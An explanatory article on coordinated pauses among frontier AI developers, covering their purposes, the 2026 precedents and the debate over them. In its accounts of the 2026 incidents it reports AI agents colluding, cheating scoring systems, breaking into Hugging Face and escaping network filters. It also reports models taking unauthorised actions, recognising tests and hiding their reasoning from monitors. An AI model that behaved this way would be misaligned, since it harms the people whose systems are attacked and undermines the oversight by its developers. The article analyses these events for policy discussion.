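# Coordinated blackout periods among AI developers: purposes, precedents and terms of agreement

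## What a coordinated blackout period is

A coordinated blackout period is a limited time in which several AI developers, by agreement or under a common rule, all refrain from one defined activity, such as releasing new models, using them for internal research, or training them. The idea applies to frontier developers, which are companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google that train AI models at or near the highest level of capability reached so far. The word "blackout" comes from other fields, including finance, where company insiders may not trade their own firm's shares in the weeks before it publishes results.

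As of early December 2026, no group of AI developers has agreed to a blackout. Single companies have stopped parts of their work for days or weeks, the US government has forced one company to withdraw two models, and several chief executives have said publicly that the industry should slow down. News reports tend to call all of this "pausing", although the stops differed in which work stopped and whether other developers stopped too.

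### How developers make and use a frontier model

A model is developed in several stages, and a company can halt one while the others continue. The first and largest is pretraining, in which the model learns to predict what comes next in an enormous amount of text. Pretraining produces a very long list of numbers called the weights, and anyone who steals the weights has the model.

In reinforcement learning, which comes later, the developer sets the model tasks, such as repairing a program or finding a fact, and rewards it for completing them well. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks*, describes a familiar problem with this method, in which models learn to earn the reward in ways their trainers never intended, such as cheating on a test. Behaviour of roughly that kind led to several of the stops that companies made in 2026. Alongside training, developers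 run evaluations, which test what a model can do and how it behaves. They also run the model to get output from it, which engineers call inference. A model with "tool use" can execute code or search the web during inference, so its mistakes can affect other people's computers.

A company can use a working model internally long before releasing it to outsiders. According to Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*, a critical commentary from late 2026, Anthropic's chief executive Dario Amodei wrote in October that the company had held back its Mythos model from February to June. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that the company polled 130 of its research staff about a preview version of Mythos in March, and that the median respondent estimated producing about four times as much with it as with no AI. (Anthropic thinks the true gain was somewhat smaller.) So the model was already speeding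 up Anthropic's research while the company was holding it back from the market.

By May 2026, Claude, the model family that includes Mythos, was writing more than 80% of the code that Anthropic merged into its systems. Researchers call the endpoint of this trend recursive self-improvement, where AI models build better AI models, in its full form without human involvement. Anthropic said in June that nobody had reached that point yet.

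A blackout that covers only one stage of development can leave a company's competitive position almost unchanged. A developer that halts releases can keep training models and use its best unreleased model to build the next one. If it halts pretraining instead, it can still improve and sell any model it has already pretrained.

### The four questions

To describe a stop completely, one has to say which activity stops, who stops, what starts the stop and what ends it.

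The activity being stopped needs a boundary that people outside the company would recognise. "Training" is too loose, since a developer runs many training jobs of different sizes and kinds at once and may stop only the large ones. The participants need to include the companies that could otherwise take the lead, and they need to stop together, either because each has promised the others or because one rule binds them all. In June, Anthropic set out a demanding version of this condition, in which several well-resourced developers at or near the frontier, in more than one country, would stop under the same conditions.

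A blackout can start on a set date or after an event, such as a model reaching a dangerous level of skill, and it can end on a set date or once a restart condition is met. Anthropic added that a credible pause must specify "who adjudicates". This is harder for a joint stop, because a company that stops alone decides for itself whether it has fixed the problem, but companies that stop together may disagree.

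Changing one of the four answers produces something with a different name. If one developer stops without a commitment from the others, this is a unilateral pause. Anthropic wrote in June that one developer could do this immediately but that it "accomplishes much less", since it would change the front-runner without creating a wider process of deliberation. If several developers stop before anyone has settled when or how they may resume, this is an open-ended moratorium. A permanent ban goes further, because its supporters do not intend the activity to resume.

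A speed limit differs from a blackout in another way, because work continues more slowly instead of stopping. The two are sometimes hard to tell apart. Anthropic, for example, now waits 14 days before using a newly trained frontier model for research on more capable ones, which stops one activity for a fixed time. But even if every developer adopted this rule, each one's 14 days would begin when its own model was ready, so the companies would seldom stop at the same time.

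### From the 2023 letter to the July 2026 statement

In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit, published an open letter calling for a pause of at least six months in training AI systems more powerful than GPT-4, which OpenAI had released that month. According to Westfield's *Anthropic calls for AI pause button to let humans take stock* (2026), Elon Musk and more than 1,000 other researchers and executives signed it. Critics replied that a pause would hold back innovation and favour whoever refused to join.

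The signatories were fairly exact about the activity, and they wanted a joint stop. But they gave only a minimum length, "at least six months", and did not say when a company could start again. The plan's main problem was that no company followed it. Within the six months, Anthropic released Claude 2 and Meta released Llama 2.

In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) still holds that the proposed pause made little sense at the time. Amodei argues that the extra months would have been of little use because models could not yet act coherently in the world or deceive anyone to any real extent, and so gave safety researchers little to study. This objection would have applied even if every company had signed.

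Three years later, one of the companies that had kept training took up the idea. On June 4, 2026, Anthropic wrote in *When AI builds itself* that the world would benefit from having the option to slow or temporarily pause frontier development. It expected to use that option if the other leading developers verifiably did the same. OpenAI had taken a different position the day before, that "democratic governments — not private companies acting alone" must ultimately determine the rules (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2026). A blackout could come about either way, through a contract among developers or a law that covers them all.

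The US government imposed a stop by official order later in June. *Why Anthropic Is Sounding the Alarm on the Next Generation of AI*, from the Council on Foreign Relations, recounts that the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to cut off all foreign nationals from its two newest frontier models, citing national security concerns that it did not define. The models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, went offline for all users for several weeks, Fortune (2026) reported. OpenAI then had to delay the full rollout of GPT-5.6 and split it into restricted tiers because officials had found capabilities similar to those that prompted the action against Anthropic.

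In one respect, this came closer to a blackout than any of the voluntary pauses of 2026. Two rivals faced restraint from the same authority on similar grounds, and neither could decide alone when the restraint would end. It still did not meet the definition. Officials dealt with each company separately and at different times, and OpenAI's restriction was milder than Anthropic's. The government had not published a rule that would let developers work out in advance what would trigger or lift a suspension; *Fortune* describes a policy with few rules and little transparency. The measures also restricted access to finished models, so they would have done little to slow the building of new ones.

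In July, 1,171 employees of frontier AI companies signed a short statement, *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). The signatories included Amodei, OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki and Meta AI's chief scientist Shengjia Zhao. They asked only that the US government back international work on technical and governance tools that would make it possible to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". They argued that every company and country is under intense competitive pressure not to slow down alone, and that the tools for a coordinated slowdown do not exist.

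The signatories wrote that industry, government and society "may need the option to buy time", but they did not call for a pause. They named no activity that should stop and no date or event that should start a stop. Some of them wanted more. Leo Gao, a researcher at OpenAI, added a personal comment that "we must coordinate to slow down the race", and John Schulman, chief scientist of the AI company Thinking Machines, hoped that developers would begin designing coordination mechanisms voluntarily, without waiting for the government. According to Nolan, OpenAI and Anthropic, which compete directly, endorsed the statement as companies within hours. Their endorsement supported having the option to slow down but did not commit them to doing so.

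### The pauses of August and September 2026

On July 21 OpenAI announced that its models had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. On July 30 Anthropic disclosed that Claude had hacked three organisations during cybersecurity tests, according to a list of the year's incidents in KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model*. Both companies stopped some training.

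On August 18, OpenAI described its pause in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*. It attributed the pause to the Hugging Face incident and to early evidence that a coming model, Astra, might reach the "Critical" level of cybersecurity skill on the company's own scale of dangerous capabilities. For two weeks OpenAI ran no reinforcement learning on the latest models it meant to deploy. Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026) reported that the company's largest planned reinforcement learning run was still on hold at the time of the announcement, while smaller training runs went ahead. Two weeks after OpenAI's announcement, Anthropic said that it had paused training of unreleased models for several weeks, after incidents that included Mythos 5 taking unauthorised actions in a test by the UK's AI Security Institute.

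Two leading rivals halted similar work in the same season for similar reasons, and the halts may well have overlapped, but each pause was unilateral. Neither company had promised the other anything, and either could have resumed at any time. In a post that The Tribune's *OpenAI pauses frontier reinforcement learning* reproduces, Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, wrote that the whole field would have to coordinate on safety standards but that OpenAI "will act unilaterally in the meantime". Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee who now works on AI standards, told Nolan that the pauses were a good first step but that the industry needed "predictable, verifiable pacing across the frontier" instead of ad hoc decisions. Meta, meanwhile, was speeding up, judging by the title of PYMNTS's *OpenAI Slams the Brakes as Meta Floors the Gas*.

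On September 12 Amodei published *We Must Pace the Frontier*, which proposes a three-step plan. First, each frontier developer would admit embedded evaluators, who are outside assessors with continuing, employee-like access to its offices, systems and staff. Second, companies in democratic countries would coordinate on safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress. Third, democratic governments would seek whatever agreement they could with authoritarian ones. Anthropic immediately and unilaterally committed to admitting embedded evaluators.

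Other leaders answered within a day or so. Altman agreed that the industry needed to "pace the frontier" and said that OpenAI would take in evaluators too, according to Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan*. Musk, who runs the developer xAI, also backed Amodei, but said that research was unlikely to slow and that companies could instead withhold new capabilities from the public. An agreement on Musk's terms would still let laboratories train models of any strength and use them internally, which were the activities that worried Amodei most.

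In September the three men agreed on a direction, but none of them committed to stopping anything on a given date or on condition that the others did so. Amodei had written that pacing "does not mean halting model training or technical progress". His essay does include a halt at the far end of a list of possible international agreements. *Развитието на най-мощните модели с изкуствен интелект трябва да се забави*, a report in the Bulgarian newspaper 24 Chasa, summarises the list, which runs from bans on plainly dangerous uses of AI, through joint testing before release and a limit on the speed of recursive self-improvement, to a broad slowdown or temporary stop. Amodei thought the last of these unlikely in the near future, because it would be hard to verify and some country might cheat.

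Eight days after the essay, OpenAI had to stop again. On September 20, an AI agent in a training run was supposed to search only a stored copy of the web, but it found a gap in the company's network filters and reached a public chatbot service. OpenAI ended that run, then paused all other training, evaluation and tool-using inference for its most capable models. The pause lasted until the company had confirmed that the gap was closed and had attacked its own defences to look for others (red-teaming). IANS's *OpenAI pauses training, evaluation of top AI models* quotes the company's announcement.

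Of all the stops in 2026, this one had the most complete set of answers. OpenAI named the activities and the models, the starting event was public, and the company stated the restart condition before meeting it. Only the second answer is missing, because OpenAI stopped alone. The company also kept its commercial services running throughout, including ChatGPT and the service it sells to software developers, as Qianlong's *OpenAI再次暂停前沿模型训练* (2026) noted.

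OpenAI resumed reinforcement learning and internal inference on October 1, after a pause that the company put at 11 days, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*. That figure counts from September 20, the day of the incident. The wider pause began later, and OpenAI disclosed it on September 25, so most of the affected work stopped for between six and eleven days. OpenAI announced the restart on October 23, about three weeks after it happened, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). A company acting alone can announce its restart late, but partners in a joint pause could hardly accept the delay, because they would have kept their own work stopped for three weeks after a rival had resumed.

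Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5 on September 22. OpenAI had not yet told anyone that it was pausing, so it would be unfair to say Anthropic took advantage of its competitor's restraint. The episode does show that one company's safety problem has little effect on a rival's launch schedule when no arrangement links them. OpenAI voluntarily gave up some competitive ground on September 28, when it halted the rollout of a new model, GPT-6.1 Astra, after its researchers raised safety concerns.

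### Anthropic's delay of November 2026

On November 30 Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put 'speed limit' on AI* reported that no incident prompted the decision and that Anthropic will wait longer if it judges in January that its safety and security work has not progressed enough. The company had also held back the full internal deployment of one frontier model and had recently paused general releases of new ones. Business Today's *Anthropic delays next AI model training by six weeks* reported that the pause on releases will last until Anthropic is better at detecting and preventing misuse, and that smaller-scale research continues in the meantime.

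Anthropic thus restrained itself at three stages of a model's life cycle at once, which no other developer had done publicly. It has used the time to move staff into security work and fix more than 18,000 security issues in its internal systems. Amodei called six weeks substantial, and WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* explains that this is because American developers are rarely more than a few months apart, and rarely more than six to twelve months ahead of Chinese ones.

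Anthropic's rivals carried on during its delay. Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026) notes that Google had released four Gemini 4 models since mid-October, the last of which, Gemini 4 Neon, came out on November 18. Anthropic's customers would have noticed little, because a delay in pretraining the next model does not hold up improvements to the current ones. The company released Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 on November 9.

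Tech Trenches complains that nobody outside Anthropic ever saw the original November date or will see the day pretraining begins, so the company is the only source for both dates. Anthropic alone also decides when its work is good enough. This complaint is largely right, but the same commentary cites the best evidence against it, a securities filing of October 26 in which Anthropic had already told investors that it was delaying the pretraining of a new frontier model by "more than a month". False statements in such a filing carry legal risk, so the delay itself is probably real. A competitor deciding whether to match it would still have to take Anthropic's word for its length.

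By the end of November there was also one document that several companies had signed. Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* describes an agreement with President Donald Trump in which Anthropic and other leading developers committed to policing their own models. As described there, the agreement does not require anyone to stop work at a set time, and Amodei's announcement went beyond it.

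In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) writes that stopping or pausing AI development is "both infeasible and undesirable", because authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first and because the benefits are great. This seems at odds with his company's statement in June that an option to pause temporarily would be good for the world. The two are easier to reconcile if he is rejecting a halt to AI development as a whole. In the same essay he asks Congress to make every frontier developer wait 60 to 90 days before using a new model to build better ones, which would be a compulsory, fixed-term pause in one activity.

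## What stopping together is meant to achieve

Much of the public argument in 2026 has been about slowing AI progress in general. The reasons people give for slowing down also apply to a blackout, but a blackout is fairly short, so its usefulness for each purpose depends on how much time that purpose needs. Investigating one accident may take weeks, while research on making AI safe may take years.

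### Time for safety research and testing

The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development* summarises several uses that Amodei proposed in September for the time that slower progress would bring. Developers could work on alignment, which means making a model's aims match what its developers intend, and on interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model. They could test models for longer. They could also improve their "operational excellence", which means running a very complicated operation with fewer careless mistakes. Amodei admitted that incidents at Anthropic came partly from imperfect filtering of broken training environments, according to Infobae's *El CEO de Anthropic escribió lo mismo que el investigador que renunció* (2026). Staff can probably fix such faults without a scientific breakthrough if they have enough time.

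OpenAI's Astra shows why testing may need more time. According to 80,000 Hours' *Why Silicon Valley can't slow down AI on its own* (2026), the researchers who tested Astra found that it could tell it was in a test about half the time, so its good behaviour there proved little. Testers also rely on the chain of thought, a written log of the model's reasoning, and Astra wrote much less in it after learning that someone was reading it. The testers told OpenAI they could not determine whether the model was safe, and OpenAI released it anyway. More weeks of the same tests might not have answered that question, since testers may first have to invent methods that work on a model that recognises tests.

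### Time to repair software

Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic held back this spring, is the clearest case for delaying a release. The model is unusually good at finding flaws that let attackers into computer systems. In the first weeks of Project Glasswing, it found more than ten thousand such flaws, all of high or critical severity, in some of the world's most important software. Anthropic concluded that the bottleneck in cyber defence had moved from finding flaws to patching them.

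A delay of this kind gives defenders time to use the model to find and repair flaws before attackers have anything as good. This head start lasts only until someone else releases a comparable model, which may take no more than a few months. If the leading developers all agreed to hold back models with this skill for a set time, the people who maintain the software would know roughly how long they had. The agreement would have to let defenders use the models during that time so they could find the flaws.

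How long they would need is unclear. Ten thousand is the number of flaws found, but the number repaired would be a better measure of what the delay achieved. AI may shorten the work. In April Claude made over 800 fixes that cut one class of errors in Anthropic's software by a factor of a thousand, and the engineer in charge thought the job would have taken a person four years. But other organisations still have to check and install their own repairs, and many are slower than Anthropic.

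### Relief from the pressure to release first

While a company holds back a model, its rivals may release a better one and win over its customers, investors and researchers. 80,000 Hours argues that this is why no company wants to slow down first, even if all of them think a slowdown would make AI safer. In 2025 OpenAI changed its safety framework so that it could relax its requirements if a competitor released a high-risk system without them. Under such a rule, one company's careless release can lower safety standards at another.

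Zvi Mowshowitz collected comments from employees who signed the July statement in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace*. One of them, Jason Wolfe of OpenAI, wrote that competition by default rewards whichever company or country will move fastest and accept the most risk.

A joint stop on releases would remove some of this reward. During the stop, no participant could lose customers to another participant's new model, and a company whose testers had doubts, as OpenAI's did about Astra, could act on them with less risk to its business. The relief would be temporary. Several companies might release models on the day the stop ended, with the progress they had accumulated during it (an overhang), and each would feel the same pressure to release again in the days before.

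### Time to investigate an incident

OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face during a test called ExploitGym, which measures how well models can exploit software flaws. OpenAI had reduced the usual safeguards to see what the models could do. It ran many agents, each a copy of a model meant to work separately on its own task. Shivam reports in *How OpenAI's AI agents found a way to coordinate* that about 1,200 agents found a way to communicate and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. Many of them believed their tasks were impossible and looked for ways to cheat the scoring system instead. About 700 eventually joined the activity against Hugging Face.

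Between July 11 and 13 the agents ran code on 41 of Hugging Face's production machines and downloaded four private code repositories, according to *OpenAI calls Hugging Face cyber breach ‘warning shot’ over autonomous AI agents* (Avcioglu, 2026). Hugging Face published an account of the attack on July 16 and blamed an autonomous agent system that it could not yet identify. OpenAI's staff found clues in their own logs only on the weekend of July 18 and 19, according to The Decoder's *New reports reveal the extent of OpenAI's loss of control*. By then Hugging Face had brought in the FBI. There had been earlier signs, as OpenAI's agents had been leaving notes for one another since May.

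Finding out what had happened took much longer. OpenAI let in three outside researchers, two from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, and one contractor from a similar group, Redwood Research. Their findings appeared in METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) on August 26, about five weeks after OpenAI disclosed the attack. Even then their review was incomplete, because OpenAI had limited them to the week of the attack and to a few days in its offices, according to The Indian Express' *After OpenAI’s bots went rogue, watchdogs were kept on a short leash*. They used AI models to help read the records, but Hjalmar Wijk, METR's chief scientist, said that these were "very credulous" and that the rogue agents' reasoning often swayed them. People therefore had to do much of the checking, which is slow.

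Whether other developers should have stopped during those five weeks depends on whether the cause was a fault in OpenAI's own network, in which case they had little to learn from waiting, or the way the whole industry trains its models, in which case they were running the same risk. Amodei takes the second view and thinks every frontier company should act as if the incident had happened to it. Some evidence supports this view, as frontier models from several companies have cheated on tests, and Anthropic and Meta reported smaller incidents of their own. Anthropic was slow to apply the lesson to itself. According to a list of complaints by Nathan Calvin, a critic of the company, in Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, it told Congress in a letter that its own model's hacks were best understood as the result of a "misconfiguration" and later walked the letter back.

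After a serious accident, nobody can know which kind of fault is involved before investigating, and this is the best reason for a short joint stop. A blackout could realistically last five weeks.

### Rehearsal

Some supporters value a short stop mainly as practice for a longer one. Anthropic pointed out in June that the inspections and trust behind earlier arms control treaties took decades to build, and that AI developers do not have decades. Mowshowitz argues that companies and governments must prepare in advance, because once a stop is urgent it will be too late to work out how to do one. Practice can also appeal to people who do not think a long stop is needed yet. Before the Hugging Face incident, for example, Mowshowitz thought it premature to force anyone to pause but already wanted the preparations.

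Anthropic's 14-day wait is the nearest thing so far to a rehearsal of a coordinated blackout. The AI Futures Project, a research group that forecasts AI progress, welcomes the wait partly as a way to practise the technique (Lifland, 2026, *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*). Anthropic can learn from it how to separate safety work, which the rule exempts, from work that makes models more capable, but it cannot learn alone whether a rival would draw the line in the same place. A two-week joint trial would test that and also expose problems such as OpenAI's three-week delay in announcing its October restart.

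### The argument for coordination

The argument for a joint stop has three premises:

1. Safety work lags behind capability.
2. Extra time would reduce the lag.
3. One company that stops alone mainly changes who leads.

Supporters conclude that several developers should stop together. This conclusion also depends on the benefits exceeding the costs, and many objections concern those costs. *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, presents the strongest supporters' view that in some realistic scenarios, humanity dies or loses control of its future unless developers give alignment research more time. Someone who finds such scenarios silly will reject the argument at the start and need another reason to want a stop, such as software repair.

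There is strong evidence that AI capabilities are advancing quickly. In March 2024, Claude Opus 3 could complete software tasks that take a person about four minutes. Two years later, Claude Opus 4.6 could complete tasks that take twelve hours. METR found that Anthropic was developing its AI about twice as fast as the year before (ABC News, *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, group says*, 2026). Human checking has not kept up. Anthropic says that code review by its staff has become a bottleneck because Claude writes so much of the code.

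It is harder to show that today's models are already too dangerous. In August Anthropic raised its estimate of the risk that its models go out of control, but only from "very low" to "low", according to The Indian Express' *Anthropic’s Dario Amodei calls for slower AI race*. METR questioned the company's methods but agreed that the risk was low. The first premise is more convincing as a claim about future models than about current ones.

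### How much time a stop would buy

Lifland uses the AI Futures Project's computer model to estimate how much different pauses would delay AI progress. A six-week delay in pretraining, with other research continuing, would put off dangerous capabilities by a median of only two or three days, although the group thinks this estimate is slightly too low. If a developer applied Anthropic's 14-day wait to every new model as progress speeds up, it would delay the full automation of AI research by about two weeks and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by about four. With the 60 to 90 days that Amodei wants Congress to require, the first delay would grow to about two months and the second to three and a half to five months.

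These figures are very uncertain, but they are small compared with the time alignment research seems to need. Amodei hopes for an extra year or two, and Lifland thinks making the risk very small would take many years. On either view, a blackout of a few weeks would do little for alignment unless developers repeated it often or stopped much more of their work. A few weeks could still be enough to investigate an accident or fix the worst of a batch of software flaws.

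The developers might also waste the time. Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which studies the dangers of superintelligent AI, doubts two of the uses that the July statement names. In comments that Mowshowitz reproduces, he asks what good "security measures" or "oversight" would be against machines that improve themselves beyond human ability. It is a fair question about AI at that level, and the signatories did not answer it. Security work is useful, however, against the failures of 2026, such as the gaps in OpenAI's network. Developers can make waste less likely by naming the work in advance and not restarting until they have done it, as OpenAI did in September.

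Another difficulty is that safety researchers may need to study the newest models, which is why Amodei saw little point in the pause proposed in 2023. New models also help with the research. In April Anthropic gave a team of Claude agents an open problem in AI safety, roughly whether a weaker model can reliably supervise a stronger one. Two people working for about a week closed 23% of the gap between poor and ideal supervision, while the agents closed 97% in 800 hours of combined work, at a cost of about $18,000. However, people had chosen the problem and written the scoring rules, and the result did not carry over cleanly to full-scale models.

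This is a good objection to stopping too early or to cutting off access to existing models, but a weaker one to pausing the development of new models now. Amodei calls current models an "almost endless gold mine" for alignment research, and researchers could keep studying them throughout the pause. The objection would become stronger the longer the pause lasted, because some problems may appear only in models that nobody has built yet.

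Delay also harms patients and other users. Amodei's father died of a disease that became curable a few years later, and Amodei thinks AI could cure most major diseases within five to ten years. ChinaTalk's *ModelTalk* discusses how much an eighteen-month pause might delay cancer cures. If AI will cure cancer, some people would die because of such a pause.

Supporters of a pause usually answer the objection that it would delay cures by pointing out that existing models would stay in use. 80,000 Hours argues that today's models alone could transform science and medicine, and that people have barely begun to use them. Better AI also cannot speed up much of medicine, since, as Anthropic notes, intelligence alone cannot reveal what a drug does over decades of use. Delaying the next model by a few weeks would therefore probably harm patients much less than delaying a finished drug by the same time.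 This reply does not cover a stop of several years, which supporters have to defend by arguing that the danger of continued development outweighs the lost cures.

### The case for a full stop

Olle Häggström, a Swedish mathematician, thinks that slowing AI development is not enough and that the only sensible thing is to stop. He compares it to driving at 90 kilometres an hour near the Grand Canyon, in fog so thick that the driver cannot see the edge. Amodei's first essay seemed to propose slowing to 50. After the second, Häggström (2026) revised the figure to 85 in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*.

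Suppose that AI begins to improve itself in earnest and that, six generations of Claude later, Anthropic can no longer stop it. A 14-day wait for each generation would then gain 84 days. Häggström considers even this optimistic, because it assumes that six generations remain and that nothing progresses during the waits.

The metaphor is persuasive to the extent that nobody can tell in advance which model will be dangerous. The inconclusive tests of Astra support Häggström, but the Hugging Face incident is evidence against him. It was a serious failure that did little damage, and OpenAI itself called it a "warning shot", so developers may get some warning before a worse one. However, OpenAI took about a week to notice the incident, and a more capable group of agents might do far more harm in that time. Amodei replies that it is possible to build AI safely, and that Anthropic would stop if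 it came to believe otherwise.

A blackout that ended on a fixed date would not satisfy Häggström, because developers would resume work without understanding the risks any better. It would come closer if no developer could restart before showing that its next model was safe.

### Whether stopping alone achieves anything

Häggström also rejects the third premise. He argues that anyone on track to destroy the world should take every chance to delay doing so, whatever competitors do. Supporters call this policy SURA, for "Stop Unilaterally and Raise Awareness". Scott Alexander, another blogger, wrote against it this autumn, and Mowshowitz and the cryptocurrency developer Vitalik Buterin wrote critical replies.

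The strongest evidence for the premise is that Google kept releasing models while Anthropic delayed its own. The strongest evidence against it comes from Amodei, who founded Anthropic because he believed one company's good practices can spread, an idea he calls the "Race to the Top". He asks new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which safety practice attracted them to Anthropic, and says those companies then take much more interest in it. Similarly, Altman promised in September to admit embedded evaluators, within about a day of Anthropic promising the same.

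If that works for evaluators, it might work for stops too, although a company gives up far more by stopping than by hosting an outside evaluator. Amodei adds that the leading company has the most influence over the others, which gives Anthropic a reason to stay in front. Mowshowitz answers in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that trying to stay in front draws everyone into a faster race towards superintelligence, and that a company can set an example from second place. Amodei concedes that it can to some extent.

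The AI researcher Jeremy Howard proposed another way for a single company to stop, in a post that Willison (2026) reproduces. The company with the best model would agree not to use it for frontier research, while everyone else could use it. Howard thinks the frontier would then stop advancing and power would be less concentrated. He does not want to slow AI down himself, and offers the proposal to test whether those who say they do are sincere. The scheme would spread power, but it probably would not stop the frontier from advancing, because the second-best company could use the model to build a better one. A joint stop avoids this problem if it covers every company able to take the lead.

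### Losing ground to China

Many opponents are most concerned about the companies that would never join, and they think a pause by American developers would give China an advantage. The American lead rests mainly on better access to computing power, and the Council on Foreign Relations warns that China is determined to close that gap. Alberto's *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* reports that in September Trump rejected a slowdown on the ground that "whoever wins AI wins". Anthropic shares part of the worry and wrote in June that a slowdown could leave everyone less safe if it let the least cautious developers catch up.

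The risk of a short stop looks modest. If the Americans lost six full weeks of progress while China lost none, they would give up about an eighth to a quarter of a six-to-twelve-month lead. They would lose less if they stopped only one activity, judging by Lifland's figures. But a stop long enough to make a difference to alignment could use up the whole lead, which is why Lifland thinks an international agreement is probably necessary. The AI Futures Project would pause AI research as soon as possible, partly to show China that the United States is serious, and then try very hard to negotiate. If China seemed set on racing regardless, it would have American companies resume as slowly as they could without losing.

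Amodei would rather extend the American lead first. He wants tighter controls on chips and chipmaking equipment, and action against distillation, in which a company trains a cheap model on the output of a better one. He argues that a larger lead over the next three to five years would leave more room to negotiate limits later. The New Indian Express's *Who gets to set AI's speed?* objects that this would require the United States to slow down while widening its lead. Both are possible if the controls slow China more than the Americans slow themselves. But the controls make it harder to persuade Beijing to accept an agreement. The Chinese state newspaper Global Times called Amodei's plan an attempt to hold back China's AI and preserve an American monopoly.

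### Who gains

Critics also distrust the people making the proposal. Fortune (2026) pointed out that when Anthropic called in June for the option to pause, it was worth almost $1 trillion and preparing to sell shares to the public. Some readers took Amodei's September essay for marketing ahead of the sale. Infobae noted that the only thing Anthropic promised to do on its own was let outsiders inspect it, and that any slowing depended on others. That was accurate in September, but Anthropic has since delayed pretraining unilaterally.

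Others suspect that the large companies want rules that keep small ones out. The economist George Stigler argued decades ago that industries usually end up controlling their own regulation. Brivael Le Pogam, co-founder of the AI video company Argil, makes the same charge against Amodei's proposed law in the commentary that Freedom Bunker reposted. Le Pogam argues that only companies that can afford many lawyers could comply with such rules, so the incumbents would write them and keep others out.

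Amodei gives this suspicion some support when he says one advantage of coordinated pacing is that developers would gain time for safety "without sacrificing commercial advantage". A joint stop tends to keep the leaders in the same order, and rivals who agree to withhold products may also break competition law. Smaller companies outside the agreement could benefit, though, because they would keep working while the leaders waited. Le Pogam's objection is stronger against a permanent system of licences and paperwork than against a stop of a few weeks that binds only the largest developers.

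Both sides cite Anthropic's conduct. Calvin points to, among other things, deals for $500 billion worth of computing power and a revised safety policy that dropped the company's earlier commitments to slow down or stop on its own. Amodei answered with his own examples, including the delay of Mythos and a costly dispute with the Pentagon. Mowshowitz accepts that these choices cost Anthropic a good deal, but thinks that circumstances forced several of them.

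The delay of November seems to have cost Anthropic's shareholders nothing at first. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, cites a Reuters report that the company's shares rose about 8% in early trading on the news. One morning's trading is weak evidence, and investors were also reacting to Amodei's proposal for a law that would slow his competitors.

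## Stopping releases, internal use or training

The drawbacks and benefits of a blackout depend mainly on which activity stops. Musk would have companies hold back releases, Amodei would restrict internal use, and the signatories of the 2023 letter wanted to stop training.

### Stopping releases

A release blackout would be the easiest kind to monitor, because a company can hardly sell a model in secret. Customers and rivals would probably notice a breach within hours. The blackout would mainly allow time for software repairs and relieve the pressure to release first. It might also slow Chinese developers a little. The AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* points out that they learn from American models by distillation, so they make less progress when the best model they can reach is older.

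Stopping releases means losing sales, and a company that waits alone can lose a great deal. TIME's *Inside Anthropic* recounts that Anthropic finished training the first Claude in the summer of 2022 and held it back for more safety testing. About three months later, OpenAI launched ChatGPT. The decision probably cost Anthropic, then a start-up of roughly 50 people, billions of dollars, and the race that Amodei had hoped to avoid began anyway. Under a joint blackout, OpenAI would have had to wait too, and Anthropic would have lost much less.

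Training and internal research continue during a release blackout. Both may speed up, because developers can use the chips that would have served the new model's customers. The gap between the best private model and the best public one therefore widens throughout the blackout.

A wider gap makes it harder for outsiders to see how fast AI is improving. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Mowshowitz discusses METR's estimate that Anthropic's progress has roughly doubled in speed. From public models alone, one could argue that progress jumped once, at Mythos, and otherwise kept the same pace, but including Anthropic's internal models makes that hard to defend. During a release blackout, governments and independent researchers would have only the older public models to study unless the companies showed them the new ones.

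### How large the jump would be

When a release blackout ends, the capability gains that developers held back reach the public all at once. The size of those gains depends on how fast models improve. *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) lists METR's estimates of the longest software tasks that models can complete, measured by how long the tasks take a person. The estimate was 4 minutes for GPT-4 in March 2023, 40 minutes for OpenAI's o1 in December 2024 and 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026. That implies a doubling about every 4.7 months over the whole period and about every 3.4 months since o1. These rates are rough, since METR's range for Opus 4.6 runs from 5 to 66 hours.

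Suppose capability doubles every four months, and developers release nothing for two months while they continue all their other work. Their internal models improve over that time by a factor of 2^(2/4), or about 1.4. If the best public model could do 12-hour tasks when the blackout began, the one released at the end could do 17-hour tasks. Without the blackout, two monthly releases would have given the public equally capable models by then, with each release improving on the last by a factor of about 1.2.

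The jump also depends on each company's schedule. A developer that releases a model every two months would lose nothing if it had released one the day before the blackout. If its next release was due on the first day, it would go four months between releases, and its customers would see capability double in one step.

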